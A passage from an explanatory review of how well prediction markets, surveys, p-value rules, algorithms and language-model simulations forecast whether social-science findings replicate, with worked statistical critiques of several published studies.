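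The markets did have a clearly lower mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and outcome (0.384 against 0.423 for the surveys). But a forecaster can lower her expected error on this measure by exaggerating. If she believes the chance of replication is 0.6 and reports $p$, she expects an error of $0.6(1-p) + 0.4p = 0.6 - 0.2p$, which is smallest when she reports 1. Market prices were further from 0.5 than survey averages, and that alone would help them. When Gordon and colleagues replaced each survey average with the share of respondents who thought the finding more likely than not to replicate, the surveys' error fell to 0.39, nearly the same as the markets'.

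Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. These rates imply that predicting that the first group would replicate and the second would not would have been right for 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets. The cut-off came from an earlier proposal about statistical standards, so nobody had tuned it to these replications.

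The traders knew something that the p-value rule leaves out. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups, partly because prices can also rank claims within each group. For yes-or-no predictions, however, the rule was as accurate as the market.

In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) tested the method on classic experiments in social psychology and decision making. The original articles had a median of about 1,000 citations. Students and early-career researchers, most of them at the University of Hong Kong, ran the replications. Each trader received $50 to trade with and could read the original articles and the replication plans.

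Of the 28 studies, 16 (57%) replicated, while the average forecast was 70% in the market and 65% in the survey. Each method predicted 18 outcomes correctly, two more than it would have by predicting that every study would replicate. Forecasts correlated with outcomes at 0.43 in the market (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 in the survey, whose interval included zero. The market's correlation was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16, a difference that is normal for such small samples.

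The market again had a lower absolute error than the survey (0.40 against 0.46). Its Brier score was also lower (0.22 against 0.24), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A constant forecast of 0.57 would have had a Brier score of 0.245. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets can complement replications but are a poor substitute for them. They also point out that using original p-values is more practical because it needs no new data.

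### Beginners and experienced forecasters

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) tested whether people with more expertise make more accurate forecasts, using 100 claims from papers posted online early in the pandemic, before peer review. The 88 "beginners" were all undergraduates or recent students at a US university, and the 98 "experienced" participants were mostly graduate students and researchers. The experienced group had published eight papers each on average and scored 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research practice, compared with 6.6 for the beginners. Both groups used the repliCATS procedure.

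Of the 29 claims tested in adequately powered replications, 19 replicated. After discussion, individual beginners were right 69% of the time and experienced participants 61%. The groups were much closer on a measure that accounts for the size of each error, scoring 0.58 and 0.57. Beginners changed their estimates more after hearing from their peers, by about 5 percentage points, and tended to move in the right direction. Neither statistics quiz scores nor experience with research on research predicted accuracy.

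These figures look weaker beside simple baselines. Always answering "will replicate" would have been right for 66% of the claims. The 0.58 and 0.57 are one minus the mean absolute error, so they share that measure's flaw. A forecaster who gave every claim a probability of 1 would have scored 0.66, better than either group. Forecasts correlated with outcomes at 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and with 29 claims neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

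The result is weak evidence against the value of expertise in general. The experienced participants knew research methods, but few could have known the subjects, which ranged from humour in Italy during lockdown to the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexicans. Thirteen of the replications also used existing rather than new data, although the forecasters had been asked about close repeats. The experienced groups classified 72% of the new-data replications correctly, compared with 54% of those that used existing data.

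Replication Markets forecast the same claims independently and set each opening price from the original p-value. The opening prices were right for 76% of the 29 claims and the closing prices for 69%. That difference is only two claims, so it doesn't show that trading made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that trading improved them. Together with the 103 pooled findings, this makes the original p-value the baseline that any more elaborate forecaster, human or machine, should beat.

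### Algorithms trained to agree with experts

SCORE's three machine systems were Synthetic Markets from Pennsylvania State University, MACROSCORE from the University of Southern California and A+ from TwoSix Technologies. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Giles and colleagues, 2022), from which Synthetic Markets grew, describes a market of software traders and demonstrates it on known replication projects. Other methods in the programme included models based on readable features of a paper, networks of linked facts, and software that breaks a text into the steps of its argument.

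Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) evaluated all three systems in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*. The teams had designed their systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. This was practical because SCORE had collected expert judgements on thousands of claims but only a limited set of replication outcomes. The systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate replicable claims from non-replicable ones.

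An algorithm can agree with experts and still miss everything that makes them accurate. Suppose experts trust economics more than psychology and plausible claims more than surprising ones, but only surprise affects whether a claim replicates. If there are equal numbers of each type of claim, an algorithm that uses only the field will tend to agree with the experts but predict replication no better than chance.

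| Type of claim | Experts' forecast | Algorithm's forecast | Share that replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, plausible | 0.80 | 0.65 | 70% |
| Economics, surprising | 0.50 | 0.65 | 30% |
| Psychology, plausible | 0.50 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Psychology, surprising | 0.20 | 0.35 | 30% |

The algorithm can identify a claim's field from the journal's name but can't detect whether the claim is surprising, which takes background knowledge. Its best imitation of the experts is therefore their average forecast for each field. Its forecasts correlate at 0.71 with theirs, which would look like a success in training. The experts have an AUC of 0.65 on these claims, but the algorithm's is 0.5 because half of the claims in each field replicate.

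Imitating experts also loses accuracy in less extreme cases. Suppose the experts' forecasts correlate at 0.45 with outcomes and the algorithm's forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the experts'. If the algorithm has no other information about replication, its correlation with outcomes is about 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.23, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.63. With 37 replications, the 95% interval around 0.63 would run from about 0.45 to 0.81, so the test could easily fail to detect the algorithm's skill. An algorithm trained on expert judgements will also tend to copy the experts' optimism.

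SCORE's leaders described the same systems a little differently, perhaps because it is hard to tell a weak signal from no signal with so few outcomes. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times that the AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but was far from accurate enough to use alone. The finding is also limited to systems from a programme that began in 2019, before current language models. The later public contest tested current models on SCORE claims.

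### People and algorithms in one market

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) put human and software traders in the same market. They trained the software traders, called agents, on the outcomes of 402 replications. A program described each paper by 41 features, such as its reported statistics, its authors' records and its journal. Each agent was based on one training paper and could bet only that a new claim would have the same outcome as that paper. For example, an agent based on a study with 80 participants that failed to replicate would buy failure contracts on new claims with similar features, depending on the price. During training, profitable agents stayed in the market and produced slightly altered copies.

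In April 2023, 97 researchers traded in six day-long events, each covering five claims from a different field. The SCORE outcomes for those claims were still unpublished, so traders could not look them up. Human traders had $25 for each claim and each agent had $500. Chakravorti and colleagues adjusted the agents' settings to balance their influence against the humans'. They also ran agent-only markets for all 30 claims and human-only markets for the 15 in economics, sociology and psychology.

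They conclude that the mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the others, but their published prices give little support for this. The agents alone priced all 30 claims between 0.61 and 0.76, which amounts to forecasting that every claim would replicate. They were right about 17, and the mixed markets were right about 16. The Brier scores work out at 0.249 for the agents and 0.246 for the mixed markets. Forecasting the base rate for every claim would also have scored 0.246.

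The same prices give an AUC of 0.62 for the agents and 0.65 for the mixed markets, so their ordering of the claims is slightly more encouraging. With 30 claims, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.2, so neither is clearly better than guessing or better than the other.

Adding agents sometimes made a good human forecast worse. For one psychology claim that failed to replicate, the price was 0.17 with people alone, 0.71 with agents alone and 0.57 in the mixed market. Across the five psychology claims, the mean absolute error was 0.38 for people alone and 0.52 for the mixed market.

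In sociology, mixing people with algorithms appears to give a lower error than people alone (0.42 against 0.54), but that advantage depends on one doubtful number. Members of a research club, who used several language models to help write a review on the preprint-review site PREreview, noticed that one human-only price is listed as 0.23 beside a contradictory forecast of "replicated". If the price was really 0.77, the error for people alone falls to 0.43 and the advantage almost disappears.

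The reviewers also objected that five claims per field are too few to rank the methods, and that beating agents that always forecast success is weak evidence for combining agents with people. A larger test would need new claims because the SCORE outcomes are now public. Traders could look them up, and a language model may have seen them in training.

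## Language models standing in for participants: the Many Labs 2 test

The classifiers and human forecasters described so far judged published papers. A simulation instead repeats the experiment with a language model in place of the participants. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing may have learned some of the associations behind human choices. Saynova and colleagues hope that effects which are real in people will show up in the model often enough to help researchers decide which studies to repeat. They don't expect the model's answers to match the full spread of human answers.

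The test used Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology studies, mostly with larger samples than the originals. Half of the studies relied on pictures, handwriting or other material that didn't suit a text-only test. Of the remaining 14, 9 had replicated and 5 had failed, including 2 where the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

### A shopping question put to four models

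One of the nine successes is a discount-shopping study that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagine buying an item and learn that another shop, 20 minutes away, sells it for $20 less. The item costs $30 in one version and $250 in the other. People are more willing to make the trip for the cheaper item, even though the saving is the same. The original study, with 181 participants, and Many Labs 2, with 7,228, both found this effect.

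The project measured the effect with an odds ratio. If 60% of people would travel for the cheap item and 42% for the expensive one, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 42/58 = 0.72, and their ratio is about 2.1. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, list odds ratios of 4.96 for the original study and 2.06 for Many Labs 2. They had already given GPT-3.5 the same 14 studies.

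Saynova and colleagues used four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and three much smaller open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered each question with a letter that stood for a point on the scale. The researchers gave GPT-4o all of a study's questions at once. They gave the open models one question at a time, along with their earlier answers, because these models are worse at following instructions. They collected 1,000 responses for each setup and ran the same statistical test as Many Labs 2. They counted a significant effect in the original direction as a prediction of successful replication.

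They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. These are the odds ratios for the shopping study.

| Model | Temp. 0.1 | Temp. 0.5 | Temp. 1.0 | Temp. 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.78 | 0.92 | not run |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2 7B | none | none | 2.31 | 1.89 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 2.09 | 1.44 | 1.27 |

"None" means that an odds ratio could not be calculated from the answers. All the ratios for Qwen and Mistral are statistically significant, and none of those for GPT-4o and Llama are. So two models predict that a well-established effect will replicate, and two predict that it will not. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer in every run, so there was too little variation to analyse.

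### What temperature does to an effect

Before a model produces a word, it gives every candidate word a score. If the scores are $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and the temperature is $T$, the chance of picking candidate $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}} .$$

A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, so the top candidate almost always wins. A high temperature evens out the chances. In the shopping study there are only two answers, and the odds of "yes" against "no" are $e^{g/T}$, where $g$ is the gap between their scores. If the gap is $g_1$ for the cheap item and $g_2$ for the expensive one, the odds ratio is

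$$\text{OR} = e^{(g_1-g_2)/T} .$$

Halving the temperature therefore squares the odds ratio. Mistral's ratio of 1.44 at a temperature of 1.0 should become 1.44² = 2.07 at 0.5 and about 1.28 at 1.5. Saynova and colleagues observed 2.09 and 1.27. So the size of the simulated effect depends on the temperature the researcher chooses, and the close match with the human ratio at 0.5 is a coincidence.

At a temperature of 0.1 the same formula gives a ratio of 38, but a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly not show the effect. Suppose the gaps are 1.50 for the cheap item and 1.14 for the expensive one. At a temperature of 1.0 the model answers "yes" 82% of the time for the cheap item and 76% for the expensive one. At 0.1 the chance of a "no" is below 1 in 80,000 for either item, so almost any sample of that size would contain only "yes" answers.

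Most of the other studies used rating scales and measured the effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose the averages differ by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. With a standard deviation of 1.5, which would be ordinary for people, $d$ is 0.2. If low temperature reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the averages stay the same, $d$ rises to 3.

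At the two lowest temperatures, Saynova and colleagues counted 12 simulated effects above 4.0 in size. The largest, 21.6, came from GPT-4o in a study of whether people see a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one. Many Labs 2 measured the same effect at 1.75, and none of the standardised differences it measured in these studies exceeded 2.0.

In three cases, changing only the temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one, or the reverse. This can happen on a scale with several options because a low temperature pulls each group's average towards its most common answer. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0, 45% of one group answer 5 and the rest answer 2 or 3, for an average of about 3.7, while nearly everyone in the other group answers 4. At a very low temperature, the first group's average rises to 5, overtaking the second group's.

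### The F1 of 0.77

The headline result belongs to Mistral at a temperature of 1.0. Three of the 14 studies produced no usable sample, which left 11.

| | Replicated in people | Failed in people |
|---|---|---|
| Effect appeared in the simulation | 5 | 1 |
| Effect did not appear | 2 | 3 |

The simulation found the shopping effect and four others. It missed an effect of calling people "consumers" on how much they trust others, and another in which students feel that being unprepared tempts fate. The false alarm came from a study of disgust and judgements about homosexual kissing.

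Precision is 5/6, or 0.83, and recall is 5/7, or 0.71, which gives the F1 of 0.77. The simulation did no better on F1 than predicting that all 11 studies would replicate, which would have scored 14/18, or 0.78.

F1 is a poor measure here because it does not count the three failures that the simulation correctly identified. Balanced accuracy, the average of the simulation's accuracy on studies that replicated and on studies that failed, is (5/7 + 3/4)/2, or 0.73, while giving the same answer for every study scores 0.50. If failure is the outcome to detect, the simulation's F1 is 0.67, compared with 0.53 for answering "will fail" every time. Of the five studies the simulation predicted would fail, three did.

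There may be a signal, but 11 studies are too few to establish it. Someone who predicted success for six of the 11 chosen at random would be right on at least five of those six about one time in five.

The simple rule that had matched the prediction markets did better than the simulation on the same studies. It predicts that a study will replicate if the original p-value is 0.005 or less. With p-values estimated from the confidence intervals that Park and colleagues list for the Many Labs 2 studies, the rule is right for 10 of the 11 studies and the simulation for 8. The difference of two studies could be luck, but the rule needs only a number that the original paper already reports, so a simulation is worth running only if it improves on the rule or adds information to it.

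### Missing samples and the choice of temperature

Saynova and colleagues dropped a study when a model failed to return an allowed letter for a fifth of the requested answers. Some models refused to answer the questions about homosexual kissing. At high temperatures the answers were often random text, and at a temperature of 1.5 Qwen and Mistral each had only five usable studies. A model gives no forecast for a dropped study, so the published scores leave out the cases that were hardest to simulate.

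Mistral's results at a temperature of 1.0 are missing three studies, two that replicated and one that did not. With those studies included, its balanced accuracy would have been between 0.58 (all three wrong) and 0.79 (all three right). It got two of the three right at a temperature of 0.5, so the true figure is probably nearer the upper end.

If every simulated participant gave the same answer, the researchers counted that as a prediction that the study would fail to replicate. This choice helps explain a pattern they emphasise, that the models rarely predicted success for a study that had failed. In 9 of the 15 combinations of model and temperature, precision was a perfect 1.0. But a model that rarely predicts success has few chances to do so wrongly. At a temperature of 0.1, Mistral predicted success for only two of 13 studies, and two studies drawn at random from those 13 would both have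 replicated 46% of the time.

The earlier GPT-3.5 results show how much this rule can matter. Park and colleagues could not analyse six of the 14 studies because nearly all the answers were identical, which they call the "correct answer" effect. Among the other eight, GPT-3.5 reproduced two of the four effects that had replicated and one of the four that had not, which suggests slight skill. If the six uniform samples are counted as predictions of failure, the rates become 2 of 9 and 1 of 5, which are nearly equal and no longer suggest skill.

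Nearly uniform answers do not necessarily reflect a stable opinion. In one of the six studies, GPT-3.5 identified as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, it identified as liberal in 99.3% of runs.

Each headline score also uses a temperature chosen after the results were in. GPT-4o's best F1 was 0.67 at a temperature of 0.5, but it fell to 0.36 at 1.0. Llama's best score came at 1.0, as did the headline scores for Qwen and Mistral, although both of those models reached 0.80 at 1.5 on their five usable studies. Someone repeating the exercise on new studies would not know which temperature to use. One study shows how fragile the scores are. Mistral's answers about the generosity of gifts gave a significant effect in the wrong direction at 0.5 and in the right direction at 1.0. If the effect had been in the wrong direction at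 1.0 as well, Mistral's headline F1 would have been 0.67.

Fixing the temperature at 1.0, a common default, removes this freedom. At that setting, the four models together detected 14 of the 29 effects that had replicated (48%) and gave false alarms for roughly a quarter of those that had not. The same studies recur for each model, so this is much less evidence than 29 separate tests. The detection rate was still higher than the false alarm rate, but GPT-4o narrowed the difference by detecting 2 of 6 replicated effects and giving three false alarms.

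Temperature is one of many choices researchers make when simulating participants. Cummins (2025) warns in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* that social scientists have paid too little attention to these choices and could produce another unreliable literature. For one case study in the journal version, Cummins generated 252 simulated samples by varying choices such as the model, sampling settings, prompt format and the background given for each participant. If researchers can try many configurations and report the best one, a simulated replication has the same weakness as the original studies it is supposed to check.

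### 156 experiments with larger models

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, ran a far bigger test with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They selected 50 articles at random from five psychology and management journals, replacing those that a model could not simulate. The articles contained 156 experiments in which participants read a scenario and responded to it. For each experiment, they simulated as many participants as the original had.

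When the original study had reported a significant main effect, GPT-4 produced a significant effect in the same direction 73% of the time, DeepSeek 76% and Claude 81%. The rates were lower for interactions, ranging from 46% for GPT-4 to 63% for DeepSeek. GPT-4 recovered 42% of effects involving race, compared with 77% of the others. Cui and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models behave acceptably push the models' answers towards socially desirable ones.

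These rates measure agreement with published papers, not success at predicting replications. Suppose that 55% of the published effects are replicable, the share of claims that replicated for Tyner and colleagues. If a model recovered 73% of the published effects, including every replicable one, it also recovered 18 of the remaining 45 percentage points, a false-alarm rate of 40%. The rate would be higher if the model missed any replicable effects. For a model that recovered 81%, the minimum is 58%. The real base rate for these experiments is unknown, and if it is nearer 80%, the problem largely disappears. But without replication outcomes, a high recovery rate could mean that the models reproduce human behaviour or that they reproduce whatever result a study's design seems to suggest.

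The original null results help separate these explanations. Where people had shown no significant main effect, GPT-4 showed one 68% of the time, Claude 80% and DeepSeek 83%. Cui and colleagues' overall rates imply that GPT-4 produced a significant result, in either direction, for about 85% of the effects that were significant in people. A significant GPT-4 result is therefore only about 1.26 times as likely when people show the effect as when they don't. If the chance of a human effect was 50% beforehand, a significant GPT-4 result raises it to 56%. Counting only results in the predicted direction would probably separate the two groups better, since a spurious effect can go either way.

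Cui and colleagues offer a more favorable explanation: simulated participants never tire or lose concentration, so they may reveal real effects that were too small for the human samples to detect. Some of the null results probably are missed effects. However, a method that finds an effect in at least two-thirds of the null results does little to help researchers tell missed effects from absent ones.

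The simulated effects were also too large. The average effect on Fisher's $Z$, a transformed correlation scale, was 0.27 for people, 0.52 for GPT-4, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.86 for Claude. The models' averages were therefore roughly two to three times the human value. Fisher's $Z$ stretches large correlations, so the exaggeration looks smaller in plain correlations, which averaged 0.25 for people and 0.34 for GPT-4.

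Much of this exaggeration would remain even if the models' answers varied as much as people's, because the experimental manipulation also shifted the models' average answers more. For GPT-4, the standard deviation within groups was 45% smaller than in people, and the difference between group averages was 147% larger.

Cui and colleagues also found that temperature hardly mattered. They reran 64 effects with GPT-4 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the average correlation stayed between 0.15 and 0.17. Differences in method could easily explain why this seems to contradict the Many Labs 2 results. Cui and colleagues chose studies with at least one borderline result, and they measured effects as correlations, which can't exceed 1. On that scale the $d$ of 21.6 becomes 0.996, and halving $d$ barely changes the correlation.

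### Newer simulations

Some later tests used newer or larger models, but most included only effects that people had already confirmed. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) simulated nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The best of 11 models, Llama with 70 billion parameters, recovered 12 of 13 hypotheses, and the smallest, with 3 billion, recovered 4. Size helped in this test, whereas GPT-4o had no advantage over the small models on Many Labs 2. Zhang and colleagues describe the human replications as consistent with the original findings, so a model that found an effect in every case would have scored perfectly.

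*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. They tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, on 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. In half of the comparisons where people had shown an effect, the simulated effect was absent or reversed. When the simulated effect was in the right direction, it was less than half or more than double the size of the human effect 54% of the time. Telling the model to act as a human participant made no reliable difference, but adding details such as age and occupation helped slightly.

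A miss rate of one half is close to that of the 2024 models on Many Labs 2 at a temperature of 1.0. With so many misses, the absence of an effect in a simulation is weak grounds for doubting a study. Simulated participants miss many effects even when they are based on detailed data about real people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions, and reports that the twins reproduced 6 of 10 between-group results that had held up in the people themselves.

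One likely reason is that experiments often depend on small changes in wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that when slight changes to a text greatly altered its meaning, human and model answers clearly differed. This was true even for CENTAUR, a model further trained on psychology experiments. The two versions of the shopping question differ in this way, by a single price.

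In *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier also simulated Many Labs 2 studies, including ones that had failed to replicate. They gave each simulated participant a profile of demographic and personality traits, which made the answers 2.4 times as variable without changing the temperature. In their pilot results, the simulations agreed with Many Labs 2 on 55.6% of the studies that had replicated and 14.3% of those that had failed. These percentages are consistent with 5 of 9 studies and 1 of 7. Without profiles, the rates were 16.7% and 0%.

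These figures are discouraging, but the 14.3% does not necessarily mean that all the other failed studies produced false alarms. If agreement requires the same significance and direction as in Many Labs 2, a significant simulated effect in the opposite direction to the original claim would count as a disagreement, even though it correctly indicates that the claim would fail. No published test appears to have run the strongest models of 2026 on a large set of studies that failed to replicate, so the false-alarm rate of these models is unknown.

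Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that success on one set of studies can't rule out systematic errors on the next. Better agreement on old studies therefore wouldn't guarantee accurate predictions for a new one, whether it is a replication or a survey experiment that nobody has run. Hullman and colleagues prefer to collect some human answers to the same questions and use them to correct the simulated ones. If people score 0.4 points lower than their simulated counterparts on average, for example, the researcher subtracts 0.4 from the simulated average. The corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the human answers alone if the simulation is reasonably accurate. But the researcher has to recruit participants and run the study, which means doing a small replication rather than predicting one.

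## Forecasting new results, and why that is a different task

Three studies from 2024 found that language models could predict the results of new experiments about as well as experts, or better. None of the three tested whether a model can distinguish findings that replicate from findings that don't, though people often cite them as evidence that models can judge replicability. A model can be good at predicting what a study will report without being able to predict whether the result will replicate.

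### Anger at work

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the unpublished results of a large experiment on anger in the workplace. The 7,665 participants, from 23 countries, saw a person react to an incident at work either with or without anger, and rated that person on six traits, including competence, warmth and status. There were 24 effects to forecast, because the effect of anger on each trait was separated by whether the person rated was male or female and whether the rater was male or female.

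Each model forecast all 24 effects 50 times, and Lippert and colleagues averaged the usable runs. They compared the averages with those of 119 researchers and of two groups of volunteers, mostly students, who had no help.

| Forecaster | Correlation with actual effects | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Students (two groups) | 0.92 and 0.84 | 0.13 and 0.17 |

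Contamination is unlikely because the models' training data ended in September 2021 and nobody had published the results. The people who wrote the prompt knew the results, but they committed to a single prompt to limit the influence of that knowledge.

The students ranked the effects about as well as the researchers did, but estimated their sizes much less accurately. So a high correlation didn't require expertise. Lippert and colleagues explain that the correlations for GPT-4 and the researchers come largely from differences between the six traits, and most people can probably guess that anger makes someone seem less warm and more out of control.

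The experiment also retested a published finding that anger signals status in men but provokes a backlash against women. The researchers expected this gender bias to appear in the new data, but it did not reliably do so. They were wrong about the claim under test even though their forecasts had a correlation of 0.87.

For example, suppose anger raises ratings of dominance by 0.8 and lowers ratings of warmth by 0.8, for both men and women. A forecaster who believes in the gender bias predicts 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women on dominance, and −0.7 for men and −0.9 for women on warmth. Her forecasts correlate with the results at 0.99, even though the effects don't differ by gender.

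The students then revised their forecasts with help from either a GPT-4 chatbot or a web search. The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with the search. The chatbot's advantage could be due to chance.

### Seventy survey experiments

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants, as in the Many Labs 2 test, but compared the sizes of the simulated and real effects instead of counting which effects appeared.

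Each simulated participant had a profile that included age, education, ethnicity, gender and political party. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90. The correlation was also strong in the version that *Nature* published in July 2026, which covers 469 effects and about 119,000 participants.

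The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Correlation doesn't measure this exaggeration, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. But a replication team that planned its sample around a doubled effect would recruit only a quarter of the participants it needed. *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report in the German newspaper taz, points out that human forecasters exaggerate too. Bickley notes that combining human and model forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

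### The real abstract or the altered one

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for instance by turning an increase into a decrease or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the original from each pair.

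People simply chose. For the models, Luo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. If a model gives word $i$ a probability of $p_i$ after reading the words before it, the perplexity of a text of $t$ words is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_i\right).$$

Suppose a model assigns the words of a four-word text probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. (In practice, models work with pieces of words.) The text's perplexity is 2.40. If an altered last word has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity rises to 3.16. The original counts as the model's choice because its perplexity is lower.

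The 15 models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The human figure rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from people who rated their expertise on the item in the top 20%. Luo and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, and the result, BrainGPT, improved on the original by 3%.

The models showed no sign of having memorised the abstracts. Their accuracy fell sharply when they were given only the sentences with the altered result, so the background and methods must have helped. The same items tended to be difficult for different models, with an average correlation of 0.75 between models, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15.

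Luo and colleagues also call the models well calibrated, because the models were right more often when the gap in perplexity was larger. That is closer to what forecasters call resolution, since calibration compares probabilities with observed rates and a perplexity gap isn't a probability.

A follow-up makes it less clear what the models had learned. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained on neuroscience text also rival or exceed the experts, and that models trained on the same text backwards do about as well. In theory, a passage has the same total probability in either direction, so a well-trained backward model should assign the higher probability to the same abstract. The backward models' scores mean that a model can do well with a good estimate of which abstracts are likely to exist, without working forwards from a method to its result.

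### Predicting publication and predicting replication

BrainBench counts the published result as correct. If that result was a fluke, a model still earns a point for picking it, and an expert loses a point for rightly doubting it. The altered abstract may be no closer to the truth, because it can report an effect in the opposite direction when there is no effect.

Suppose that 50 of 100 published positive findings would replicate, which is roughly the rate in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, though neuroscience may differ. A model that always guesses the published result would score 100% on a test like BrainBench. Treated as replication forecasts, its answers would predict that all 100 findings replicate, and 50 of those predictions would be right. Its AUC would be 0.5 because every finding gets the same forecast.

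A less successful guesser could do better or worse than 50%. Let $a$ be the share of replicable findings for which the model picks the published version, and $b$ the share of non-replicable findings for which it does. If picking the published version counts as "will replicate" and picking the altered one as "will fail", then

$$\text{BrainBench accuracy} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{replication accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

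BrainBench accuracy depends on the sum of $a$ and $b$, and replication accuracy depends on the difference between them. With a BrainBench score of 81%, replication accuracy could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. As the BrainBench score rises towards 100%, that range narrows to a single value, 50%. A small gap in perplexity could still indicate a model's uncertainty, but Luo and colleagues did not compare the gaps with replication outcomes.

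There are reasons to expect $a$ and $b$ to differ, but they point in opposite directions. Real effects should fit better with the rest of what a model has read, so they would be easier to predict. But researchers tend to look for effects that earlier papers suggest. If some of those papers were wrong, a new false positive on the same theme will also be easier for a model trained on them to predict.

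The same problem affects other tests that use published results as the answer key. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Some of the correct predictions could be of results that would not replicate. Cui and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the agreement between their simulations and published results "replication".

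### How close the survey experiments come

Hewitt and colleagues' archive avoids much of this problem. The original researchers had preregistered their experiments, and the archive includes unpublished ones, so a study didn't need a positive result to be included. The samples were also large, averaging about 1,700 people per experiment. A sample that size, split into two equal groups, gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for the invented exam study of 80 students. The recorded effects should therefore be fairly close to what a repeat of the same experiment would find, so predicting them well is close to forecasting a replication.

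A replication project, though, usually starts with claims that already have one positive result. Ranking those may be harder than ranking a mixture of strong effects and clear nulls. If the effects in a replication project varied half as much in size as those in the archive, a correlation of 0.85 would fall to about 0.63 under the usual assumptions. Replication forecasters can see the original p-value, which partly compensates for this difficulty.

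The archive also leaves out much of what replication teams test, including laboratory tasks, analyses of existing records and studies in other countries, because its participants were American adults answering survey questions. Bickley mentions some differences in accuracy even within the United States, favouring white and Republican samples. The *Nature* version adds 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once. According to taz, these studies involved field experiments. GPT-4's correlations were lower for the megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

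Behaviour seems particularly hard to predict. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated the 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing views and behaviour on climate change in 62 countries. They used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The simulated effects missed the real ones by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice the error of regressions fitted to human data. The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed or which policies they supported.

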